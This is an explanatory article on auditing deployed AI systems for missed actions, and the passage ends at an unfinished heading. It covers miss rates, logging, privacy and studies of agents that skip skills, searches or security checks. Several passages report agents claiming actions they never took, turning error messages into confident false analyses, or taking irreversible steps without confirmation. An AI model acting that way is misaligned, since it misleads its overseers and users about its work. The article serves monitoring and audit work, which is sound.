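# Auditing deployed AI sessions for actions the model should have taken but did not

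## What is a missed action, and what does an audit for it do?

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, write software and run scheduled jobs, often with nobody watching. Besides doing things wrong, these systems can miss actions they should have taken. For example, a system might answer from memory when it should have searched, or keep a customer in a chat when it should have called in a person. An audit for missed actions is a recurring review of records of real use. Auditors look for missed actions, estimate how often they occur, and check whether later changes make them rarer.

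A public example from January 2026 involved ChatGPT. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." Its model had no training data later than September 2024, so it could not have learned the news in training, but ChatGPT also has a web search tool. *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), an account of the test in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that Claude and Gemini answered correctly, and that Claude could do so because it had a search tool.

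Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question again. This time ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center's analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, attributes the first answer to inconsistent decisions about when to search. This is an inference from a handful of answers, since the companies do not disclose how their systems decide when to search. Still, old training data alone cannot explain why the answer changed.

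*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior". CJR called them a product defect, arguing that companies advertise live search as the way to keep answers current. The two disagree about what the system was supposed to do, and auditors have to settle that before they can count missed actions.

### The basic terms

A **session** is one complete interaction between a deployed AI system and a user (or a job that triggers the system), from first input to last output. A **trace** is the stored record of a session: the messages, the tool calls (requests that the model sends to other software, for instance to run a search), their results, and the settings and versions in use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things after the session. A trace can mislead a hasty reader because the two may not match. For example, a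 flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight when no reservation exists in the database.

An **expected action** is something the system is supposed to do when stated conditions hold. A **due session** is one in which those conditions held. A **miss** is a due session in which the expected action did not happen. The **miss rate** is the number of misses divided by the number of due sessions, not all sessions.

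The opposite error is an **undue action**, in which the system takes an action that was not due. Practitioners also call this overtriggering. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, includes cases in which agents took irreversible steps without asking for confirmation. An auditor can count such a case as an undue action if the rule concerns the irreversible step itself, or as a missed action if the rule requires the agent to ask before any irreversible step.

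**Omission** means leaving out something needed, and **commission** means doing or stating something wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the distinction to AI-written clinical notes, which may lack something they should contain or include a wrong statement. A single session can contain both errors, as when ChatGPT left out the search (omission) and then denied a real event (commission). A reader can see the false statement in the session and check it, but the missing search leaves no text to check, and many misses come with no false statement.

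A **silent failure** is one that produces no error, alert or complaint. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as a failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form that person can act on. That definition fits cases where a signal exists but gets lost, whereas a missed action may never produce a signal.

### Why the log has no entry for a miss

The running example is an invented bank whose support agent, an AI system that chats with customers, handles 50,000 sessions a month. The agent must hand a customer over to a human when the customer reports suspected fraud, and in one month it handed customers over in 1,500 sessions. Every session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the customer reported suspected fraud and whether the agent handed the customer over.

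| | Agent handed over | Agent did not hand over |
|---|---|---|
| **Due:** the customer reported suspected fraud | Correct handover; the log has an entry | Miss; the log has no entry |
| **Not due:** the customer reported no such thing | Undue action; the log has an entry | Correct inaction; the log has no entry |

An ordinary log records only events, so the software writes a line with the time and session number when the agent hands a customer over, and nothing when the agent carries on chatting. The bank can therefore find every handover with one query and check whether each was due. It can't find misses this way, because a session where the agent should have handed over looks the same in the log as one where it was right not to, and there are far more of the latter.

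The log also doesn't record that a handover was due. A customer might report fraud by writing "there's a payment here I don't recognise", and no software logs that as a fraud report unless somebody has built it to. The evidence is in the trace, but a person or a program has to read it and judge whether a handover was due before the session can go into the "due, not acted" cell. So the bank knows two numbers, 50,000 and 1,500, but not how many customers reported fraud, which it would need to calculate a miss rate.

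### The main kinds of expected action

Searching is one kind of tool use, and an agent can miss other tool calls too. *5 silent failure modes in production AI agents*, a post by a developer writing as zvone187, describes an agent that announced in a Slack thread that it was now calling the tool that sends alerts. It had written the call as ordinary text instead of making it, so no alert went out. The post comes from a vendor of agent software and gives no rate for this failure, but it shows how a missed action can look like a completed one to anyone reading the chat.

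Some agents must also choose when to open a **skill**, a packaged set of instructions that they first see only by name and description. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote from two traces in which the prompt told the agent to consider its skills before starting. In one, the model MiniMax M2.5 had to build a chart with the D3 software library. It wrote a step-by-step plan that mentioned no skill, and it never opened the *d3-visualization* skill installed for that purpose. In the other, GLM-5 named three skills it was going to load for a cruise-control task but opened only one. Both runs failed. However, strong models sometimes finish a task without the relevant skill, so Liu and colleagues warn that success rates alone can make a failing skill system look healthy.

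A model may need to ask a clarifying question when the instructions or the facts conflict. *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI models as long-term personal assistants, includes a case where a Gemini model looking after a food business finds that an inspection and a pickup overlap. The model tries to ask about the conflict on day 10, when the contact is unavailable, and never tries again, although the deadline is not until day 22. A check that only looks for an attempt to ask would pass this session.

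An agent should check its work against the right standard before reporting it as done. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the work passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of code) but fell short on security. An agent that looks only at the test results will report such work as finished. The traces came from two datasets chosen for their relevance to security, so the 170 failures are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday programming.

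An agent fails to warn the user when it has seen the relevant fact but does not pass it on. *AgentAbstain* closely analyses 25 cases, including some in which the agent read a signal that an action was restricted and ignored it, and others in which it resolved a contradiction by itself without telling the user about it.

Handing over to a human is the expected action at the invented bank, and real banks have had trouble with it. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes chatbots that recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words, and customers who got stuck in loops and couldn't reach a person. One customer complained that a chat agent had promised to open a dispute but none ever appeared, though the complaint doesn't make clear whether the agent was software or a person. Much of the industry used simple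 rule-based chatbots at the time, so the report's description of the technology is dated, but the legal concern remains. *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a recent article on the legal news site Mondaq, points out that a chatbot can receive a message that may invoke a legal right and fail to send it where it legally should go.

### The audit cycle

Few studies directly examine the whole cycle. Researchers and practitioners have mostly described its steps one at a time, and some steps are supported by much better evidence than others.

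The auditors first define the expected action by stating what the system must do, under which conditions, and what counts as having done it. At the bank, they would have to decide whether "I don't recognise this payment" is a report of suspected fraud, and whether giving out the fraud team's phone number counts as a handover.

Next, the auditors sample sessions, because nobody can read 50,000 a month. They mostly read sessions without the action, since misses occur only there. They can choose which of these to read with a **screen**, a quick filter that sorts sessions into likely and unlikely misses, provided they also read some of the sessions it marked as unlikely.

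A person or a **judge**, which here means a language model used to decide whether a session contains a failure, then reviews each sampled session. The reviewer decides first whether the action was due, and then whether it happened.

The auditors log each miss. A useful entry identifies the session and the system version, quotes the words that made the action necessary, and notes what the system did instead. These entries let the auditors see which misses share a cause and recur.

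The team turns a recurring miss into a **scenario**, a repeatable test case with a starting situation and a rule for passing. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, and advises teams to include cases where the model should not take the action. Without those cases, an agent that hands over everybody could pass all of the bank's scenarios.

The developers then change the system. They may rewrite the agent's instructions or stop relying on the agent to remember. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested a separate step that picks out the relevant skills before the agent starts work. The developers run the scenarios on the changed version before release.

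The last step is the **re-audit**, a later audit that follows the same rules to check whether the change reduced the miss rate. The auditors draw fresh sessions for it because the developers could see the scenarios while they worked on the fix, and real customers may report fraud in words that no scenario contains.

### How an audit differs from testing, alerts and complaints

Pre-release tests run before any customer is affected, and a team can repeat them on every change. But Anthropic notes that they create false confidence when they do not match real use. Wu runs a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automatic checks, and over eight weeks he documented 22 incidents in which it failed silently. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them in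 advance, although checks of this sort blocked 87% from recurring. This is one man's study of his own system, and many of the incidents were faults in the surrounding software, not actions the model missed. Still, it suggests using written tests to stop known failures from returning and having someone read real output to find new ones.

Live alerts cover real use, but they go off when something happens, such as an error, a timeout or a number crossing a limit. The bank could set an alert for a sudden drop in handovers, but it could not tell from the alert whether fewer customers had reported fraud or the agent had missed more of the reports. If the agent had been missing the same share since launch, there would be no drop to detect.

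A review that follows a complaint starts only when a customer notices a problem and reports it. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Complaints can reveal kinds of misses that nobody had thought of, so they are a good source of new expected actions to audit. However, they cannot give a miss rate, because they leave out the sessions in which the action was due and the customer said nothing.

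An audit is most similar to simply reading transcripts. Anthropic recommends that teams read a sample every week, but concedes that coverage is inconsistent, that reviewers tire and differ from one another, and that the result is usually an impression rather than a number. An audit adds a written rule for which actions the model should have taken and a defined method for drawing the sample, so that someone else can repeat it next quarter and compare the results.

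## Why do missed actions go unnoticed?

When the bank's agent misses a fraud report, the customer still gets a polite answer and the chat ends normally. The log has no entry for the missed handover, the customer doesn't know that the bank's rules required one, and staff watching the dashboards see no sign of a problem.

### An empty record can mean several things

An empty log can mean either that no action was needed or that one was missed. zvone187 describes agents that stopped answering direct messages in Slack, though the agents themselves were almost never the cause. A separate program receives each message first and either passes it on or drops it. Dropping a message is usually correct, for example when somebody has only edited an old one. But the program's log entries for dropped messages were hidden unless a developer turned on a debugging option, so the log looked the same whether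 a message had been wrongly dropped or none had arrived.

In Wu's personal-assistant system, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. He worked through six explanations, and the data ruled out each one. The Mac's security rules were blocking the scheduled backup job from accessing the disk, and they were also blocking his diagnostic tools. The tools returned empty output, which his system recorded as normal.

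The bank could make the same mistake if its logs show no handovers over a weekend. It may be that nobody reported fraud, that the agent missed every report, or that the logging broke.

### A good answer hides a missing step

A language model usually writes a complete answer even when it has skipped something or received bad data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines APIs (interfaces programs use to request data from each other) that return bad data without reporting an error. The researchers measured such failures in 15 real APIs and tested what agents do when a suspect result comes with a warning.

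The agents noticed the warning, since their stated confidence fell and many mentioned it, but most still gave a number. They should have declined to answer, and mostly did so only after the researchers added a short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined". That instruction cut the share of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

In one of Wu's incidents, a nightly job was supposed to look for patterns across about 290 notes. One malformed character made a request fail, and a logging bug put the resulting error messages where the job expected its data. The model should have reported that its input had failed, but it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" based on the error messages. The system sent this out as a routine digest, so to the reader the job appeared to have run normally.

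A skipped step may also do no visible harm. An agent can finish a task without opening the relevant skill, and code can pass its tests with a security check missing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* traced how security omissions at one stage carried through to later stages in systems where several agents work in sequence.

Sometimes the agent does nearly everything and misses only the step that a person would have seen. zvone187 describes a scheduled job that sorted bug reports under a 300-second time limit. It created a GitHub issue, opened a ticket and updated a spreadsheet, but ran out of time before announcing the result in Slack. The scheduling software relied on the agent's own report, so it recorded the run as delivered. Anyone checking the ticket or the spreadsheet would have found the work in order.

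### Users rarely know what they should have got

Users can't complain about a missed action unless they know the agent should have taken it. A bank customer who asks about an unfamiliar payment may be satisfied with a clear explanation of how card payments appear on statements. The customer can't see the agent's instructions, so they can't know that it should have sent the question to the fraud team.

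Users who notice a problem seldom report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, an AI assistant for software developers. Over nine weeks, 372 users held about 6,300 conversations and used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons in only about 120 of them, or 2%. The researchers could assess about 67% of conversations by also inferring satisfaction from the wording of users' next messages. But this method still depends on users being annoyed, and users who don't know that the model missed an action have no reason to be.

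*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected practitioners' experience for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users answer them. Users may also find reporting too burdensome or not know they can do it.

The resulting error can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites one deployment, reported elsewhere, where feedback suggested a quality of 34% but the corrected figure was 83%. A single deployment doesn't show how large the error usually is. Statisticians call such feedback data "missing not at random" because whether a session gets a rating depends on the quality the analyst wants to measure.

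User feedback may also make a system look better than it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, includes monthly counts of thumbs ratings, and 75.7% of those from October 2024 were positive. The study cautions that people who rate replies are a self-selected group and that rates from this group should not be compared directly with rates in general traffic. For missed actions, the bias could easily be towards praise, since users can give a thumbs-up to a fluent answer that should have included a search.

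Users leave few comments, but these can evidently point out problems that models overlook. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases with users' feedback than without it. Model judges nevertheless often preferred the versions written without feedback, so somebody has to read the comments and not leave them entirely to a model judge.

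### Dashboards count what the agent did

Companies that run agents at scale monitor them closely, but mostly for things that happen. An article published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a team whose agents run hundreds of sessions a day. Software checks every finished session for loops, high cost and tool errors, and people review only the sessions it flags. The article recommends setting alerts on cost first, because a sudden rise in cost almost always means a bug.

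This works well for an agent that calls the same tool over and over, but a missed action tends to produce the opposite pattern. If the bank's agent answers a fraud report itself instead of handing it off, the session is probably short, cheap and free of errors, so the filter would classify it as healthy. The same article lists "Did the agent actually do what it said it did?" among the questions that monitoring should answer. Checking this would catch a false claim that the agent made a handover, but not a handover it never considered.

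The software counts handovers automatically, so a dashboard can show how many happen per day. Showing a miss rate would also require a count of the sessions in which a handover was due, which the software doesn't have.

### The counting problem in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon sells a service that scores agents and includes two evaluators made for skills. AWS released the service generally in 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*) and describes the scoring in its documentation (*Skill evaluators*). One evaluator judges whether the skill the agent opened suits the task, and the other judges how fully the agent followed the skill's instructions.

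Both evaluators produce one result each time the agent opens a skill. If the agent opens three skills in a session, each evaluator produces three results, and if it opens none, they produce none. AWS describes this as "expected, not an error".

Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's sessions in a month call for a skill on disputed payments. The agent opens it in 200 of them and, by mistake, in 10 others. If the first evaluator judges every case correctly, it produces 210 results with an average score of about 95%. The agent failed to open the skill in the other 800 sessions that called for it, a miss rate of 80%, but those sessions don't affect the average. The score would be the same if only 200 sessions had called for the skill and the agent had missed none of them.

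Neither evaluator covers a skill that the agent failed to open, though the judge in the instructions evaluator goes through the steps of an opened skill and marks those the agent skipped. Customers can write their own evaluators, but any that use AWS's built-in information about skills also run only when the agent opens one. Custom evaluators that look at a whole session can't use that information.

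Other parts of the service come closer to detecting missed actions. One general evaluator, which AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* lists as the goal success rate, judges whether the conversation met the user's goals. It runs even if no skill was opened, but it can overlook a missing handover that the bank's rules required if all the customer's questions were answered.

Customers can also give AWS a list of the tools the agent should call in a session, along with statements about how it should behave. A missing call would then show up against the list, but someone must first decide which calls the session required. Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, a developer's account of the service, points out that nobody can prepare correct answers for live traffic in advance, so continuous monitoring of live sessions can't use them. Teams can compare tool calls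 in batch evaluation, which they run on sessions they have already collected.

A zero could also have a technical cause, which the bank would need to rule out. The service recognises an opened skill by certain signals in the trace. If the agent's software doesn't record those signals, even sessions with opened skills produce no results. AWS provides a diagnostic for this, which an auditor should run before treating sessions without results as possible misses.

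### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Wu's June 2026 study records how long failures lasted and who finally noticed them. His system sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses eight language model providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, he documented every incident that reached the running system, stayed hidden for a time while all automatic indicators looked healthy, and ended in a full written investigation. He sorted the 22 incidents by how the error had escaped notice.

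| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A messaging app changed how long messages looked to the user |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran for five days in a reduced mode |
| Software discarded an error or its explanation | 5 | A digest failed for two days, and the alert left out that a free quota had run out |
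| The system turned bad input into plausible false output | 4 | The invented "platform crisis" |
| Someone left out an operating step, or a diagnostic tool failed unnoticed | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour case began when the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the surrounding software used the file as a control file and began instructing the model to reply with only an acknowledgement. Another component removed such acknowledgements before sending messages, so users who wrote to the assistant received nothing for 13 hours, even though every component was working as designed.

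Whether a check covered the point of failure affected how long an incident lasted more than the complexity of the code did. Faults inside a program usually showed up at the next run. The longest-lasting faults were in the connections between programs, such as the step from finished code to a scheduled job, where no test ran.

The person who caught about 70% of the failures by reading noticed, for example, that a digest "looked shallow" or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu made this reading a weekly half-hour session with no coding allowed, and it continued to find more than the automatic checks did. Unit tests caught almost none of the failures, partly because, as Wu acknowledges, the study covered only silent incidents, and a fault that the tests caught never became one.

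In Wu's review of 15 incidents, the existing checks prevented none, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of problem. Checks added later blocked at least half of the problem from recurring in 13 cases (87%), but this figure is based on the operators' judgement of their own checks, not on a long period of watching for repeats.

Checks can also fail silently. Wu discovered that 67 of his checks had been running empty instructions for months and passing every time. He found them when he deliberately broke something that one of the new checks was supposed to catch, and the check still passed.

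The study is one man's account of his own system, and it has other limits. Wu classified the failures with Claude, which also helped write the investigations and the paper, and no independent coders checked the results. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The study also includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so it may omit some that went unnoticed for even longer. Because many of the incidents were software faults, they are good evidence about why failures go unnoticed but poor evidence about how often a model fails to act.

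In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate part of the human reading. By then he had labelled 24 incidents, and 16 of them had no faulty text for a program to read. A program reading the system's output could fully detect only three of the incidents and partly detect another five. The share found by a person, 70%, could be higher because a person can also notice that a message never came. Wu knew what his system should send and when. The bank's customers lack that knowledge, and an auditor who reads only what the agent wrote will lack it too, unless the records also show what should have happened.

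### What the log needs to contain

There is no established standard for what to record. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and practitioners told them that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". The list below is therefore based on the reasons above that missed actions go unnoticed and on practitioners' advice, not on experiments comparing different kinds of logs.

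An auditor needs to know what the agent could have done. If the handover tool was switched off during the session, the agent couldn't have used it, and the fix is different. The auditor also needs to know which skills were available. According to AWS's documentation, three of the agent frameworks AWS supports record the catalogue of available skills, but the Claude Agent SDK and agents that read skills as ordinary files do not. Teams using those have to save the catalogue separately.

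The log must also preserve the conditions that made the action due. At the bank, these are mainly the customer's words, but they could include a warning from the payment system that the agent could see. The log should include the versions of the model, its instructions and the handover rule. Without them, an auditor who finds more misses in September than in August can't tell which change to examine.

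Recording decisions not to act is especially useful, because otherwise they may leave no entry in the log. After the trouble with dropped Slack messages, zvone187's team began giving every dropped message one of 14 reason codes, such as one for channels the agent was not allowed to use. Developers can now look up a missing message and see why it was dropped. The bank could likewise require its agent to record "no handover" and a reason whenever a customer mentions a payment problem and the agent does not hand them over.

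Such an entry gives only the agent's own explanation. An agent that doesn't recognise a fraud report will give a wrong reason or none, so auditors still have to read the conversation. Requiring the entry may also change the agent's behaviour by reminding it that handovers exist. The bank should therefore introduce the requirement before it first measures the miss rate, or treat the requirement as part of a fix.

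Finally, the bank needs to connect each session to what happened later. A reopened ticket, a call in which a human took over the case, or a loss to fraud can reveal a miss that went unnoticed at the time. These events are often recorded in other departments' systems, so the bank needs a shared session or customer number to link them to the session. They are only leads, since a customer can lose money despite a prompt handover, and a missed handover may not lead to any loss.

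Here is what the record of one missed handover at the invented bank might contain.

| Field | Entry | Who or what adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 20417, 18 September 2026, 14:02 to 14:09, complete | Chat software |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 31, handover rule 3 | Chat software |
| Tools available | Transaction search, card freeze, handover | Chat software |
| Skills | Available: card disputes, travel notices. Opened: none | Chat software |
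| Actions taken | Transaction search, succeeded | Chat software |
| Decision not to act | No handover, reason "billing question" | Agent |
| Handover queue | Open, no entry for this session | Queue software |
| Later outcome | 21 September: customer phoned, fraud team opened a case, loss of £240 | Fraud department |
| Evidence that handover was due | "There's a payment here I don't recognise" | Auditor |
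| Finding | Due, not handed over: miss | Auditor |

The handover queue entry deliberately comes from a different system so the auditor can check any handover the agent claims to have made.

The bank also needs a count of sessions that doesn't depend on the traces. The CNCF article recommends that an agent never wait for its trace to be saved. This is sensible for customers, because service continues when the storage system is down, but the traces from that period can be lost. The bank can detect the loss by comparing the number of traces with the number of chats its web server opened. Wu adopted a similar rule after finding that a nightly report counted 19 sources as analysed when four had never reached the model.

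### Trace standards are still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for the fields in software traces, so that different programs can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the list of tools available to the model an opt-in field. A team that keeps the default settings may therefore record every tool the agent called but not the others it could have called.

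OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is unfinished (its status is "Development") and advises existing software not to switch to a newer version by default. Two systems at the same company may therefore store the same conversation in different ways. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, describes how version 1.37 replaced a separate event for each message with three fields that together hold the chat history. Auditors should note which version produced each trace.

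Newer versions make audits easier by including a standard event for evaluation results, added in version 1.38. The fields that OpenTelemetry lists for it include the evaluation's name and a label such as "pass" or "fail", which the bank could use to attach the auditor's finding to the session. These fields have since moved to a separate collection of conventions for generative AI, which is also still in development according to TrueFoundry, another software vendor. TrueFoundry adds that capturing message content is opt-in. That default makes sense for privacy, but a trace without the customer's words can't show whether a handover was due.

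### Privacy limits what anyone can audit

Reading real sessions means reading what people told a system when they believed no one else would see it. At a bank, this includes names, debts and account numbers. The CNCF article treats redaction as non-negotiable and recommends removing sensitive data before the log is written, because many people will search the logs when something goes wrong.

Redaction software that deletes too much may remove the merchant's name from "I don't recognise this payment to ...", and the auditor may be unable to tell whether the customer was reporting fraud or asking about a fee. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "merchant A", preserves more of the meaning. But deleting names doesn't guarantee anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from work on AI agents that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a user.

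Consent requirements and contracts restrict who may read the sessions. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. These restrictions affect outside auditors most. If the bank lets them see only the sessions of customers who agreed, the miss rate they measure applies only to those customers, who may differ from the rest.

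To avoid exposing individual conversations, Anthropic's Clio reports patterns across many sessions, and its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A tool like this could show that the agent had handed over far fewer customers than had asked about unknown payments, which would be a good reason to investigate. It couldn't confirm any individual miss, because someone has to read what the customer wrote and check what the agent did. The bank could also run a judge inside its own secure storage and release only the findings, but people would still have to read some of the sessions to check the judge. Neither approach is settled practice, as participants in the NIST workshops were still asking how to review logs while preserving privacy.

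Retention periods limit how far back an audit can go, and they can skew the sample of older sessions. Ordinary Claude conversations are subject to retention limits, but those that users rated stay available for longer, so *Who's in Charge?* had to use rated conversations to study changes over time. The researchers consider the trends informative but don't treat the rates as representative of all use.

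The bank can reduce this problem by auditing a sample of conversations before it deletes them and keeping the findings. It would then know the old miss rate, but it couldn't apply a new definition of "suspected fraud" to the deleted conversations or check whether last year's reviewer had been too lenient.

If the bank stores no conversations, it can't calculate a miss rate for past sessions. It can still count handovers and test the agent with invented customers. It can also look for people who used the chat, got no handover and reported fraud by phone soon afterwards. But it won't know whether they mentioned the fraud in the chat, and it won't find customers who mentioned it but never called.

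## How often do AI systems fail to act when they should?

Published rates of failure to act range from about one session in a thousand to more than half of all cases. Most come from controlled tests, in which researchers choose the tasks and so know in advance what the system should do. Others come from researchers testing commercial products on staged cases. Only a few come from ordinary use, where someone has to read each session and decide whether the system should have acted.

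### Skills that agents leave unopened

The most detailed measurements concern skills. Liu and colleagues used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a public set of agent tasks that each come with files, a program that checks the result, and relevant skills. They installed the relevant skills every time and added 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public skill market. Three models with publicly available weights (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times with each number of irrelevant skills. Only that number changed, so the researchers could attribute changes in behaviour to it.

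The agents opened an average of 73.6% of the relevant skills when no irrelevant ones were installed, and 27.4% when 1,000 were. The share of runs in which an agent opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Even 100 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills opened by 16 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model.

The agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead of the right one. Even with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, at least three-quarters of the skills each model opened were relevant. An evaluator that scores only opened skills, like Amazon's, would therefore have found little wrong.

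Task success fell much less. The share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts dropped from 51.6% to 38.6%. GLM-5's success rate hardly changed when the researchers added 100 irrelevant skills (57.3% to 56.1%), although it opened far fewer of the relevant ones. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The skills still helped, since the three main models solved only 27% to 34% of tasks with no skills installed.

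The models could recognise the right skills. When Liu and colleagues gave them the same task and list of skills but asked them only to choose, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant skills from the library with 1,000 irrelevant ones. GLM-5 picked 82.5% this way but opened only 20.9% while working on the tasks. The agents seem to lose track of the skills when they have to choose them and do the work at the same time.

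In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% they opened with no extra skills. Hiding only the descriptions had almost the same effect. The main problem was therefore the many descriptions that each sounded like something the agents might do, rather than the length of the list. Telling the agents to consider their skills before starting raised the share to only 44.6%.

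These rates depend on SkillsBench's labels for which skills are relevant, and an agent might do just as well with another skill. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the library from 5 skills to 100 in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, the labelled skill's share of the skills that agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success stayed stable. They conclude that opening the labelled skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Liu and colleagues checked their own data for such substitutes and found that agents opened a close match for a missed skill in fewer than 1% of runs, so substitution can't explain their result. An auditor at a company with many overlapping skills would need to make the same check.

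A test by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In January 2026, Vercel tested ways to get coding agents to use documentation for features too new to be in their training data. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, the agent did not open the documentation skill in 56% of cases, and the pass rate was 53% with or without the skill. After Vercel added an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file the agent always sees, telling it to use the skill, the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases and the pass rate rose to 79%. When Vercel put a compressed index of the documentation in the same file, the agent passed every test.

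Vercel attributes the perfect score to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. That explanation is slightly overstated, because the agent still had to open the files that the index lists. Vercel also added a line telling the agent to prefer the documentation to its memory, so the test can't separate the index's effect from the instruction's. The company doesn't give the number of cases, and it reports the 56% before describing how it removed ambiguous prompts and other faults from its tests.

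An instruction that prevents one missed action can cause another. In one test, an agent told to start by opening the skill wrote the web page correctly but left out a required change to a configuration file. An agent told to start by exploring the project made both changes.

### The model can matter more than the software around it

Gao, Zhong and colleagues collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and often control money) for *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026). They made the skills available to seven combinations of model and agent software. Each combination carried out 40 security reviews of real contracts containing 120 known flaws. The researchers did not tell the agents to use the skills, and they counted a skill as opened only if the agent read its full instructions.

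| Model and agent software | Reviews in which the agent opened a skill | Known flaws found without skills | Known flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
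| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

Codex appears twice, once with a model that opened skills in every review and once with a model that never did. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model determines whether an agent uses its skills, and that more capable models use them more. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second. Opus 4.8 never opened a skill, but it was hardly a weak model, since it found the second-highest number of flaws without skills. Models may differ in how often they open skills for reasons other than capability.

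The researchers did not decide which reviews required a skill, so opening no skills does not mean a miss rate of 100%. GPT-5.5 found 18 more flaws, which suggests that the skills were worth opening. GLM-5.1 found five more even though it opened skills in only three reviews, and Opus 4.8 found two more without opening any. Differences that small could be due to chance, or perhaps to the agents having seen the skills' names and descriptions.

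A miss rate is specific to a particular model. If the bank replaces the model behind its support agent, the old miss rate may no longer apply, even if nothing else changes.

### Security steps missing from code that passes its tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* classes 48.2% of its 170 silent failures as omissions, in which the agent left out a necessary security control. In the rest, the agent acted but introduced a new weakness (30.6%) or added an inadequate defence (21.2%). There were about 82 omissions in 1,030 traces, or 8%.

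To find the failures, the researchers selected code that ran and passed the available tests. They then checked it with an automatic security scanner and a scoring rule for dangerous patterns, such as passing a user's input straight to the operating system. A researcher reviewed every case that either method flagged. In one example, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

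The 8% could be too low, because nobody reviewed code that neither the scanner nor the scoring rule had flagged. It could also be too high for current systems, because all seven agent frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may leave out fewer controls. Since the frameworks all used the same model, the study also can't show how much the rate varies between models.

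### What AI note-takers leave out

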